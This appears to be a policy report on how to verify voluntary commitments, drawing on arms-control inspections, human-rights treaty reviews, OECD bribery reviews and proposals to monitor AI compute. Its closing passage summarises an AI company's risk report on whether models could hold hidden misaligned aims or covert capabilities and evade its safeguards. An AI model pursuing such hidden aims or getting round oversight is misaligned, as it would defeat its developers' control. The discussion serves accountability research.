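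The Asia Group expects companies to use the framework to report on their New Delhi commitments as well. But none of the code's 11 actions is to publish statistics on how people use AI, so a company could answer every question and still omit the data it promised by June 2027. The OECD could fix this by adding one question that asks for a link to the data and its publication date. The framework may also be new to six of the eleven New Delhi signatories that The Asia Group names, because Meta, Cohere and the four Indian companies were not among the thirteen companies that had promised by February 2025 to report through it.

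### A pledge with no reporting duty

A tracker has more work when signatories have no duty to report. In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, technology companies signed an accord to combat deceptive uses of AI in that year's elections. The accord did not require them to submit regular reports on each commitment, so the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, had to write to each company to assess its progress.

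The published correspondence, which begins with Schrantz's *Request for Amazon statement on AI voluntary commitments before January 16th* (2025), shows that the Brennan Center sent its requests on 18 December 2024 and gave companies until 16 January to respond. It asked them to address each numbered commitment separately and link to public evidence. It asked companies that had also signed the 2023 White House commitments to cover both sets. It had already gathered what it could from press releases and from companies' replies to letters US Senator Mark Warner sent in May 2024. It had found no reply to the senator from one signatory, the software company Gen.

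ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, answered the same day with a link to an update on its election work. On the deadline, the chip designer Arm sent one paragraph about technology for tracing where digital content comes from. Google replied a day late. For the elections accord, it pointed to an update that the Brennan Center already had, but it went through the White House commitments by number and in detail. Amazon answered twelve days late, after a reminder, with a general statement about its AI safety work that covered watermarks and red-teaming but did not mention elections.

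The answers were hard to compare because each company had chosen its own format and level of detail. Some of the evidence was also weak. As evidence that it had kept the White House commitment on information sharing, Google listed its signing of the Seoul commitments. For the commitment on marking AI-generated content, it listed the elections accord. A new promise is not evidence that a company kept an earlier one, and a template limited to actions and dates would have excluded both entries.

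The Brennan Center told companies that it would base its evaluation on their written responses. It collected these self-reports without any official authority, which is a useful precedent for other outside groups. But collecting them took staff time and reminders, and no company had promised to respond.

### Whether reporting reduced torture

Reports are worth this effort only if they have some effect. The best evidence that they can comes from the Convention against Torture. In the 2019 study, Creamer and Simmons followed 154 parties to the convention from 1988 to 2014. They measured each country's record with a published score that covers torture, state killings, disappearances and similar abuses, and that adjusts for monitors applying stricter standards over time. One unit on the scale is one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely countries differ.

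A simple comparison of states that report with states that don't would be biased by the selection effect, so the study used a two-step method. The first step estimated how likely each country was to undergo a review in each year, based on its wealth, population, political system, past human-rights record and earlier reviews. It also accounted for whether neighbouring countries reported and whether the country had a national human-rights institution.

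The second step gave more weight to countries whose behaviour was unexpected. In the simplest version of the method, a reviewed country that had an 80 per cent chance of review gets a weight of 1.25 (1/0.8), and one with a 20 per cent chance gets a weight of 5 (1/0.2). This stops the kinds of countries that nearly always report from dominating the reviewed group. Creamer and Simmons then compared the countries' scores two years later.

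The estimated effect of a single review was 0.150 units, which was barely distinguishable from zero and, in some versions of the analysis, indistinguishable from it. Repeated reviews mattered more, with each additional cycle of report and review associated with a score about 0.235 units higher. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, while President Néstor Kirchner was removing authoritarian figures from the army and police. Ukraine's rose by 0.185 over the same period, after the Orange Revolution.

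Creamer and Simmons's own comparisons imply that one more round of reporting and questioning in Geneva does as much for human rights as the first year after a revolution. They call this effect modest and think its size makes it more believable, but an effect that large would be surprising. It gives some reason to suspect that part of the estimate reflects differences between the countries that the method failed to remove.

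### Willing states

The obvious objection is that a government that already intends to reduce torture may also be more willing to report on it. An earlier paper, *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (Creamer and Simmons, 2015), supports part of this objection. It found that a government's commitment to human rights and its institutional capacity strongly influenced whether it submitted reports. Its neighbours' reporting habits also had a strong influence, which suggests that some governments report because others in the region do.

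In the 2019 study, countries that never reported started with better average scores than those that did, but the regular reporters later overtook them. So the countries that reported were not simply the best performers. They may still have been the ones that most wanted to improve, however, which their earlier scores would not show. A country with a bad record and a new reforming government, for example, has plenty of room to improve and good reason to report.

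The other reply is a sensitivity test, which measures how large a hidden difference between reviewed and unreviewed countries would have to be to undermine the result. The effect stayed significant at the usual 5 per cent level until the assumed difference reached 0.1 units, and at the looser 10 per cent level up to 0.16. Creamer and Simmons describe 0.1 as a little under a third of the effect, but it is about 43 per cent of 0.235. A hidden advantage of 0.1, about half the size of Ukraine's improvement, would make the finding doubtful by the usual standard. The method accounts for many signs of willingness, such as whether a state lets individuals complain to the committee, but a change of mind inside a justice ministry would not appear in the data.

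The result is still better evidence than exists for most reporting systems. Repeated cycles in which a government reports, outsiders respond and experts ask questions probably have some effect. The data cannot separate the effect of the written report from that of the responses and questions, but the weak result for a single review suggests that submitting a report achieves little by itself. Companies report annually under the Hiroshima framework, but no committee questions them in public about their answers.

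### How a report reaches people who can act on it

Creamer and Simmons argue that reports work mainly through people inside the country. Campaigners, journalists and members of parliament learn from a review what the treaty requires and where their government falls short, and they gain an occasion to raise the subject. Their first evidence is shadow reports, the alternative accounts that outside groups send to the committee. For the 49 reviews they examined between 2007 and 2014, the committee typically received more than five shadow reports per state report, and in most years domestic groups sent more of them than international groups did.

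Groups wrote more shadow reports where torture was worse, but how candid the government's own report was made almost no difference. An evasive report can therefore still start a useful process, though local groups in the most repressive countries were reluctant to write anything. Autocracies often submit reports that hide problems. New democracies report less often than other states, but their reports tend to be unusually good.

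The study also searched leading newspapers in fifteen Latin American countries. Coverage of the torture committee rose sharply in the year of a review and continued into the next. Politicians in the legislatures of Chile, Argentina and Mexico cited the committee when they argued for new laws. In 2009, the committee told Chile to bring its definition of torture into line with the treaty. A first bill failed, and a second became law in 2016, but without a clause that would have ruled out amnesties and time limits for torture. Mexico passed a much stronger law on torture in 2017, five years after the committee criticised the old one.

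These cases show that politicians used the recommendations, although some politicians might have found other arguments for laws they already wanted. Creamer and Simmons do not claim that the committee caused the laws. They chose Latin America because its free press and active campaigners made the process likely to work there, so the cases cannot show how often it works elsewhere.

*The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019), a study of several treaties, documented four ways in which reporting can lead to improvement. It can prompt domestic mobilisation. Officials may also come to accept a treaty's standards through repeated contact with the experts. They may learn how to fix problems and build the capacity to do it, since a government has to gather statistics before it can report them. Finally, the committees' conclusions gradually make the law more precise.

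The learning route could plausibly work inside an AI company, where a team that has to describe its incident procedures may discover that it has none. Mobilisation would need an audience that knows the reports exist and has some influence over the company, such as customers, employees or legislators.

Argentina's case suggests that written exchanges sometimes need to be backed up by visits. In 2004 the committee recommended a national body to inspect prisons and investigate torture. The legislature had still not created one in 2012, when members of a UN subcommittee on torture visited the country. A senator who supported the bill urged colleagues to pass it quickly because the visitors would return, and Congress approved it that November.

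## Inspections and other independent verification

Arms-control treaties also start with self-reports, but they give each party several ways to catch a false one. A government first makes a baseline declaration of what weapons it has and where it keeps them, and then notifies the other side of changes. Inspectors visit some of the sites and compare what they find with the declaration. Each government also watches the other with its own satellites and other intelligence equipment, which diplomats call national technical means.

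### How New START checked a declaration

New START used all four methods. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers and bombers at 800, deployed or not, so that neither country could keep a large reserve for a sudden build-up. Twice a year, each government declared how many warheads it had deployed, how many were on land-based and submarine-launched missiles, and how many were at each base, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

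Notifications kept the declarations up to date between those dates. Russia had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, and again when it arrived. Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier. The Arms Control Association explains that the notifications made it easier to track weapons by satellite.

Each country could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many re-entry vehicles, each holding one warhead, were on each deployed missile. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles themselves. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

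Even a small sample of ten missiles a year made large-scale cheating risky. Suppose one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, and inspectors chose missiles at random. One inspection would have a 10 per cent chance of finding an overloaded missile, and ten would have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The State Department argues that the risk of detection could deter Russia from making false declarations.

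The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications under New START between February 2011 and early 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. The treaty allowed each country 18 inspections a year, or 324 in total over nine years, so they used practically their whole allowance.

### What changed when the inspections stopped

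The United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. NTI's *The End of New START* recounts that the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022 and Russia refused. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but said it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later that year stopped sending its own data and notifications in response.

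American officials could still count most of the launchers. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms-control experts, judged that satellites could probably confirm compliance with the limits of 700 and 800, but that the warhead limit would be harder to check. Satellite photographs of a missile silo don't show how many warheads are under the missile's nose cone.

The State Department was highly confident that Russia did not go far above any limit in 2024. It also thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times, so it could not determine whether Russia had complied. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that even this partial finding came from national technical means. A country can therefore learn quite a lot from intelligence without inspectors. The State Department acknowledged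 that inspections and data would have left some uncertainty too.

Russia apparently didn't build up its deployed forces after inspections ended, so fear of inspectors can't have been the only thing keeping it near the limits. Both countries had planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits, and loading extra warheads onto missiles takes time and money. If Russia did go slightly over the limits afterward, inspections may have prevented that earlier. More clearly, they let each government know what the other had done.

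The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, having already used its only permitted extension. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump called instead for a new treaty, and six days after the expiry Russian officials said they would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). In September, the Kremlin's spokesman called new talks long overdue, according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). In November, Kolinichenko's *Трамп допустил проведение инспекций ядерных арсеналов в США, Китае и России* (2026), for the Russian news channel Vesti, reported that Trump was open to inspections in the United States, Russia and China under a future deal.

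### Nuclear safeguards and undeclared sites

New START dealt with weapons that both sides openly had. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), inspectors have the harder job of showing that a country has no weapons programme. The treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the records against their own measurements. They also seal containers and install cameras to tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

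An audit of declared material can miss an undeclared programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly checking its declared material. In response, the IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it must also declare activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and fuel research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more kinds of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

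North Korea's case shows that nuclear safeguards can detect a false declaration but can't by themselves stop a weapons programme. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. It refused the agency access to two suspected waste sites, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that people who cite North Korea as proof of the treaty's failure overlook its role in detection. They seem right about detection, since the inspectors caught the false declaration within months. Other governments then had years to respond and did not stop the programme.

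CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This is a good compliance record but little evidence of the treaty's effect, because countries that wanted the bomb badly enough may have stayed outside it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left before its first test.

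### Estimating the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from this selection effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). As CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains, their unit of analysis was one country in one year. They first estimated each country's likelihood of ratifying the treaty from its observable characteristics. They then matched members with non-members that looked very similar, including in that likelihood, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons.

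The estimated probability that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for countries outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent for members. Of the 13 earlier statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

As in the study of torture reviews, the method can't account for differences that researchers can't measure, such as a wish for nuclear weapons, which governments have good reason to hide. Fuhrmann and Lupu's sensitivity tests suggest that an unmeasured difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the question may be impossible to settle because no one can assign countries to the treaty at random.

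The data are also limited. Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a few cases can change a result. Even if the estimate is right, it measures the effect of the whole treaty. Members also get access to civilian nuclear technology and risk sanctions if they cheat, so the study can't show how much of the effect comes from inspections.

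### Chemical weapons and the Syrian declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members declare their stocks and production sites, and inspectors watch them destroy both. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its stockpile, the last of more than 72,000 tonnes that members had declared.

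Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014 for destruction abroad. Measured by declared stocks destroyed, Syria was on its way to full compliance. But in April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

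OPCW specialists had doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration since 2014. They found traces of chemicals that Syria had not declared, and the government repeatedly amended its declaration without resolving the discrepancies. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in, and the OPCW estimated that it might need to examine more than 100 sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another country at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

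The inspectors confirmed that the chemical stocks Syria declared were destroyed. This removed a large quantity of dangerous chemicals from a war zone, but the inspectors could not confirm that Syria had declared everything. A tracker based on the share of declared stocks destroyed would have given Syria a perfect score while it still had sarin.

### Why inspections are hard to agree on

A more intrusive inspection system might have found Syria's hidden stocks, but governments rarely agree to one. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is the other information inspectors would gather. A deal needs enough transparency for one side to detect cheating by the other. But if inspections also reveal the other side's weaknesses, the inspecting country may do better by dropping the deal and exploiting them.

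In their model, one country can arm in secret and another tries to detect it. In return for not arming, the first country gets a better settlement of their disputes. In simplified notation, the first country will keep its promise if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a country's secret effort produces weapons in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other country detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other country can offer for compliance. G is what the first country gains by becoming armed, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future slightly. The left side is a cheater's expected loss, because the reward ends if the effort either succeeds or is detected, and the right side is its expected gain.

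Suppose λ is 0.1. If the other country has a 20 per cent chance of detecting an unfinished effort, a cheater loses the reward with probability 0.28 (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). If inspections raise the chance of detection to 80 per cent, that probability rises to 0.82, and a reward about a third as large is enough to deter the country from cheating. But the same inspections may make the country easier to attack, and if they reveal too much, no reward can make the deal safe for it.

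Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq in the 1990s. The Iraqi office responsible for concealing weapons programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors needed access to both. At the time, the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at such sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

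Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships because no one could build such a large ship in secret. Limits on air forces would have required inspectors, since a factory could switch from making civilian aircraft to making military ones. Britain opposed inspections partly because it didn't want other countries to see how low its stocks of war material were.

Arms control negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance while revealing less. The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final system gave inspectors much less access. At one production plant, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the design of the permitted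 ones. The covers placed on re-entry vehicles during New START inspections worked on the same principle.

The historical documents show that officials worried about exposure, but it is harder to show that this worry decided each case. Soviet leaders came to see inspections as less dangerous in the mid-1980s, when they were also reconsidering much of their foreign policy. Coe and Vaynman also argue that the 2003 Iraq War would not have happened if inspections had posed no threat to Saddam's regime. That assumes disarmament would have satisfied the United States, although by their own account it was also trying to remove Saddam.

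A neutral inspectorate could ease the problem by reporting only whether a country complied, if both sides trusted it to keep everything else secret. Iraq had good reason not to trust its inspectors to do this. Inspectors' independence therefore matters to the inspected country as well as to the one that wants the results.

### Monitoring without an inspectorate

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel landmines but has no standing inspectors. Governments report each year on the mines they hold, destroy and clear. Members can vote to send a fact-finding mission to a country they suspect of a breach, but they have never sent one.

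Civil-society groups do most of the checking instead. In 1998 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of such groups, set up the Landmine Monitor, which has published a report every year since 1999. Its researchers, many of whom live in the countries they cover, compare official statements with casualty records, press reports, field visits and information from mine-clearance teams. They also cover countries that never joined the treaty, so a government can't avoid scrutiny by staying out or failing to report.

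This kind of work exposed a violation in Yemen. In 2013, journalists and Human Rights Watch, one of the groups behind the Monitor, documented minefields that government forces had laid near the capital in 2011. Yemen's government admitted the violation in November 2013. The investigators had no right to enter military sites, but mines can be discovered through the injuries they cause and by clearance teams.

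The Monitor's researchers can't enter military depots to count mines, so they rely on governments for stockpile figures unless officials invite observers. Their method works best when a breach leaves evidence in public places. It would suit AI pledges about published documents or harm to users much better than pledges about what happens inside a company.

### Which AI pledges outsiders could verify

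AI pledges fall into three groups, according to how much access a verifier would need.

| Access needed | Examples of pledges | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Publish a safety framework; publish usage statistics; describe a model's abilities and limits | Whether the contents are accurate |
| The model | Keep dangerous abilities below a threshold; build safeguards against misuse; mark AI-generated images and audio | Whether users get the version that the verifier tested |
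| The company | Protect model weights; assess risks before internal deployment; hold back a model that is too dangerous | Whether the company showed the verifier everything relevant |

An outside group like the Landmine Monitor could check the first group of pledges without anyone's permission. But verifying the New Delhi usage figures would require comparing them with the company's records.

Government institutes can do some of the checks that require access to a model. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and then OpenAI's o1. They measured abilities in areas such as biology, cyberattacks and software development, and published their results. The institutes designed and ran these tests themselves, so a result could contradict a company's claim that its model is below a threshold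 for helping with cyberattacks.

Pre-deployment testing is still much weaker than an arms inspection. New START gave each country a right to inspect and let its inspectors choose which missile to examine. An AI company that has made only a voluntary pledge can decide which model to submit, how early, and with how much technical access. The company can also release a model that tests poorly unless it has promised not to or a law forbids it. An institute that has only a few days with a model may miss abilities that users discover later. As a simple improvement, institutes could publish a list of the models they tested before release, with dates, even if the detailed findings stay secret. Trackers could then check one of the companies' main promises from Bletchley Park without seeing anything sensitive.

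Testing a model can't show whether thieves could steal its weights. A security auditor would need to check who has access to them, examine the company's logs and perhaps hire specialists to attempt a break-in. The auditor could keep the details secret and report only whether the company met an agreed standard. That would still be more informative than the low disclosure scores for weight security under the White House commitments.

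Internal deployment is even harder to see from outside. A company can use a new model for its own research or programming months before the public hears of it. To check whether the company assessed the risks first, a verifier would need dated test results, records of who used the model and for what, and interviews with staff. Outside reviewers of company risk reports already see some such material, on terms the companies agree to. Employees who can safely report a breach would be another source, and the company couldn't choose which of them came forward.

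### Proposals for verifying agreements on AI computing

A government that joined an AI treaty might worry more about a rival secretly training a powerful model than about companies' documents. Most research on this problem focuses on computing power, because the most advanced models need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. No summit pledge limits how much computing power anyone may use, so this research is preparation for possible future agreements.

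Satellites can find large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model, answering users' questions or forecasting the weather. American intelligence agencies had much the same problem with Russian missiles, because they could count the missiles but couldn't see the warheads.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report, describes six ways to close this gap. It considers security features inside AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower protection. The methods are largely independent, so if one fails, the others may still work. However, engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

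Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, worked out one scheme in more detail in 2023. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory. The owner would keep a record of how it trained each model, including the data and the code. Inspectors would then read the fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask for the matching training records. They could repeat small parts of the training to check whether those records would have produced those weights. Governments would also have to track where chips go after manufacture, since inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

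Other researchers want to observe the hardware from outside, so that verifiers don't have to trust the chip or its manufacturer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records the data entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips. Inspectors could use the recordings to check the owner's account of what the chips were doing. The proposal is only a schematic design, and someone would still have to work out from the recordings whether the computing followed the rules. A separate check would have to show that the owner had no undeclared clusters, which is the kind of problem inspectors failed to solve in Syria.

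Electrical measurements are closer to a practical test. A chip's power use changes with the kind of work it does, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses readings of the current flowing into an NVIDIA H200, an advanced AI chip. The recordings cover training, answering users and work unrelated to AI. Some include training during work declared as answering users, so researchers can test whether a verifier would notice. Experiments on a single chip can't show how well the method would perform in a working data centre, which would have thousands of chips and kinds of work that the tests didn't include.

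*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares governance mechanisms and finds that those best suited to verifying a treaty mostly need more research or are still speculative. Those that governments could use today, such as export controls and records from cloud-computing companies, are of limited use for verification. The paper also finds problems that better devices would not solve. A treaty limit on training compute would need constant adjustment as methods improve, and it is unclear what counts as one model when a developer keeps refining a model or combines several. Negotiators would have to agree on a counting rule, as arms-control negotiators did for bombers, before inspectors could check compliance with the limit.

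## Review by experts and by other governments

Checking many pledges requires someone to judge whether a law is strong enough or a safety test thorough enough. Most treaty systems give this job to independent experts or officials from other governments. These reviewers question the party about its report, compare its answers with evidence from its critics, and publish a written finding that others can cite without repeating the work.

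| Review | Who reviews | What they judge | Can the reviewed party block the finding? | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN treaty bodies | Independent experts | Whether the state meets its treaty duties | No | Written replies on a few urgent recommendations |
| Universal Periodic Review | Other governments | Any human-rights issue | No, but it can decline recommendations | Next review about five years later |
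| Paris technical expert review | Experts whom governments nominate | The report and progress towards the NDC, but not whether the NDC is adequate | No | Questions from other governments, then the next report |
| OECD anti-bribery reviews | Officials from other member countries | Laws and how well the country enforces them | No | Progress reports and, if needed, extra reviews |
| October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report | Staff of an outside evaluator | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | Yes, but Anthropic did not | None required |

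### From state report to grade

A UN treaty body usually sends written questions to a government about the report it has submitted. Under a newer procedure, the treaty body sends its questions first, and the government's answers serve as the report. Civil-society groups submit their own evidence. A government delegation then answers the treaty body's questions in public, typically in two three-hour meetings. Afterwards the treaty body adopts "concluding observations", which contain its concerns and recommendations.

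The Human Rights Committee follows up only two to four of these recommendations, which it picks for immediate attention, and asks for a reply within a year, according to the Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *State Follow-up Reports*. Most other treaty bodies have a similar procedure, with deadlines of 12 to 24 months. ISHR, a Geneva advocacy group, notes that civil-society groups can also send follow-up reports.

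The committee then grades the replies from A to E. In ISHR's summary, an A means that the reply or action is largely satisfactory, and a B means that it is partly satisfactory. A C means that the government's action or information is irrelevant or missing, a D means that the government sent nothing even after reminders, and an E means that it acted against the recommendation.

The Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *Status of follow-up to the concluding observations* records how slowly follow-up went for Armenia. In July 2012 the committee asked Armenia to reply within a year on three recommendations about police violence in March 2008, complaints of torture and the independence of judges. Armenia replied two weeks late. A local group, the Helsinki Citizens' Assembly in Vanadzor, sent its own account in January 2014, and two months later the committee gave Armenia C grades and asked for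 more information. Armenia sent its second reply in June 2015, after a reminder, and its third in April 2016, three months before its next full report was due.

The grades mix what a government did with how well it replied. *Follow-up to Concluding Observations* (Centre for Civil and Political Rights, 2015) recounts that in July 2015 the committee's members discussed a separate grade, C3, for states that openly refuse to follow a recommendation but take no step backwards. Anyone tracking AI pledges would likewise have to decide whether to grade a company that admits it won't publish a safety framework differently from one that sends a long, evasive answer.

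A high grade doesn't show that the committee caused the change. Portugal received an A on domestic violence in October 2014, after it widened its legal definition, according to the Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *Follow-up report to the Concluding Observations shows progress in Portugal and Angola* (2014). But Portugal had ratified a European convention on violence against women in February 2013, which gave it a separate reason to change its law.

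Few people hear about the grades, and campaigners cannot use grades they don't know about. ISHR (2017) praised the committee's approach as pioneering but found that it had no strategy for publicising the results.

### Changes that recommendations caused

*The (In)effectiveness of UN Human Rights Treaty Body Recommendations* (Krommendijk, 2015) examines what recommendations achieved in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland. Krommendijk's book, *The Domestic Impact and Effectiveness of the Process of State Reporting*, covers the six main UN human-rights treaties in the same countries. He counted a recommendation as effective only if the government changed something because of it.

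By this test, most recommendations were ineffective. Officials often answered that existing policy already complied with the treaty, or dismissed the committee's advice as too general or poorly informed. Recommendations had more influence when domestic groups, members of parliament or courts took them up.

New Zealand's law on smacking fits that pattern. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child urged the government in 1997 and again in 2003 to stop allowing parents to use force to discipline children. The government did not introduce a bill, but Sue Bradford, a Green member of parliament, did so in 2005, and parliament passed it in 2007. Her side could cite the committee's criticism, but local campaigners had wanted the change for years and might have won without it.

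Creamer and Simmons found a larger effect in their study of torture reviews, possibly because their data included many countries with much more room to improve than these three democracies. They also measured changes in a country's overall record, whereas Krommendijk traced individual recommendations, and a government may improve its general practice without being able to name the recommendation that prompted it.

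### Governments as reviewers

In the Universal Periodic Review, governments review each other's human-rights records. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected member states, has run the process since 2008. Each UN member in turn submits a report, and the UN human-rights office adds summaries of UN findings and civil-society evidence. Other governments then question the member's delegation and make recommendations in a three-and-a-half-hour session. The reviewed government accepts some recommendations and "notes" the rest, which means it declines them.

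Attendance has been very good, although the United States did not appear for its review in November 2025. Governments may find it easier to accept a process in which everyone takes a turn and nobody issues a verdict. However, they are not neutral reviewers. The political scientists Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found in 2018 that governments went easier on their strategic partners, even though a government was more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than the same recommendation from another state.

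UPR Info, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, reported in 2014 that governments had at least partly carried out 48 per cent of recommendations by the midpoint between reviews. Many recommendations ask a government to "continue" its efforts or to finish a reform described in its own report, and governments accept these far more readily than demands for a specific new step.

Suppose a government receives 200 recommendations and acts on 96 of them, or 48 per cent. If 60 of the 96 asked it to continue something it was already doing, the review prompted at most 36 new actions, or 18 per cent of the total. Ministries may already have planned some of those 36. But a recommendation to continue might have stopped the government from abandoning a programme, so counting none of the 60 could understate the review's effect.

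A tracker can narrow this uncertainty by recording when each action first appeared in a bill, budget or official plan. If an action appeared before the review, the review may still have sped it up or strengthened it. Interviews with officials and records of parliamentary debates can help show whether it did, though officials may credit a review out of politeness or deny its influence out of pride.

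The Paris Agreement's technical expert review avoids political argument by not judging whether a government's nationally determined contribution (NDC) is adequate. Governments nominate experts to a common roster, and a team from several countries checks whether a government's biennial report follows the reporting rules. The team also considers the government's progress towards its NDC and lists improvements for the next report. Other governments can later question the government in a public session.

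The rules governments adopted in 2018 forbid these teams to make political judgements or to review whether an NDC or the domestic policies behind it are adequate. A team can point out that a country used the wrong method to estimate methane from landfill sites, but not that it chose a target it would meet without any new policy. The global stocktake considers whether all the plans together are enough, but does not assess countries individually.

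This limit lets experts correct emissions figures without reopening the argument over who should cut most. It also means that a favourable review is not evidence that the pledge is ambitious.

### Repeated rounds against foreign bribery

The OECD's reviews of foreign bribery are much more demanding. Countries that joined its 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention agreed to make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials. Since 1999 a working group of these countries has reviewed each member in successive rounds. In the first round, the group examined whether the country's law met the convention's terms, and in later rounds whether prosecutors used that law.

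Officials from two other member countries lead each review. Since the second round, they have visited the reviewed country to question prosecutors, companies, journalists and civil-society groups. The full working group then adopts the report, and the reviewed country can argue against a finding but cannot veto it. Two years later the country reports in writing on what it has done, and the group decides whether it has carried out each recommendation fully, partly or not at all. If progress is poor, the group can order an extra review, send a high-level mission or issue a public warning.

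The working group ordered an extra review of the United Kingdom after the country's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation in December 2006 into arms deals between BAE Systems and Saudi Arabia. The group's 2008 report sharply criticised Britain's failure to modernise its bribery law and warned that foreign business partners and development banks might start to check British companies more closely. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010.

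British officials had not got the idea from the OECD, however. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, had proposed a new bribery law in 1998, and a draft bill had failed in 2003. The reviews probably helped revive a stalled plan. Pressure from the United States also mattered because American prosecutors were investigating BAE themselves. In a 2011 study of many countries, Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman found that governments were about twenty times more likely to enforce their own bribery laws if American authorities had already acted against one of their companies. That makes it hard to credit peer review alone for the convention's successes.

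The OECD's repeated rounds still have an advantage over a single review. A government knows that the same group will return with its earlier recommendations, and reviewers can see whether the government has acted on them since the last visit.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed outside reviews of an AI company so far concern Anthropic, which publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 report was 186 pages long and covered February to July, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

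Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases considered. Anthropic was less sure about its safeguards in the worst case, where a model has pervasive misaligned aims that the company does not know about. It said the safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to mitigate harm from such a model.

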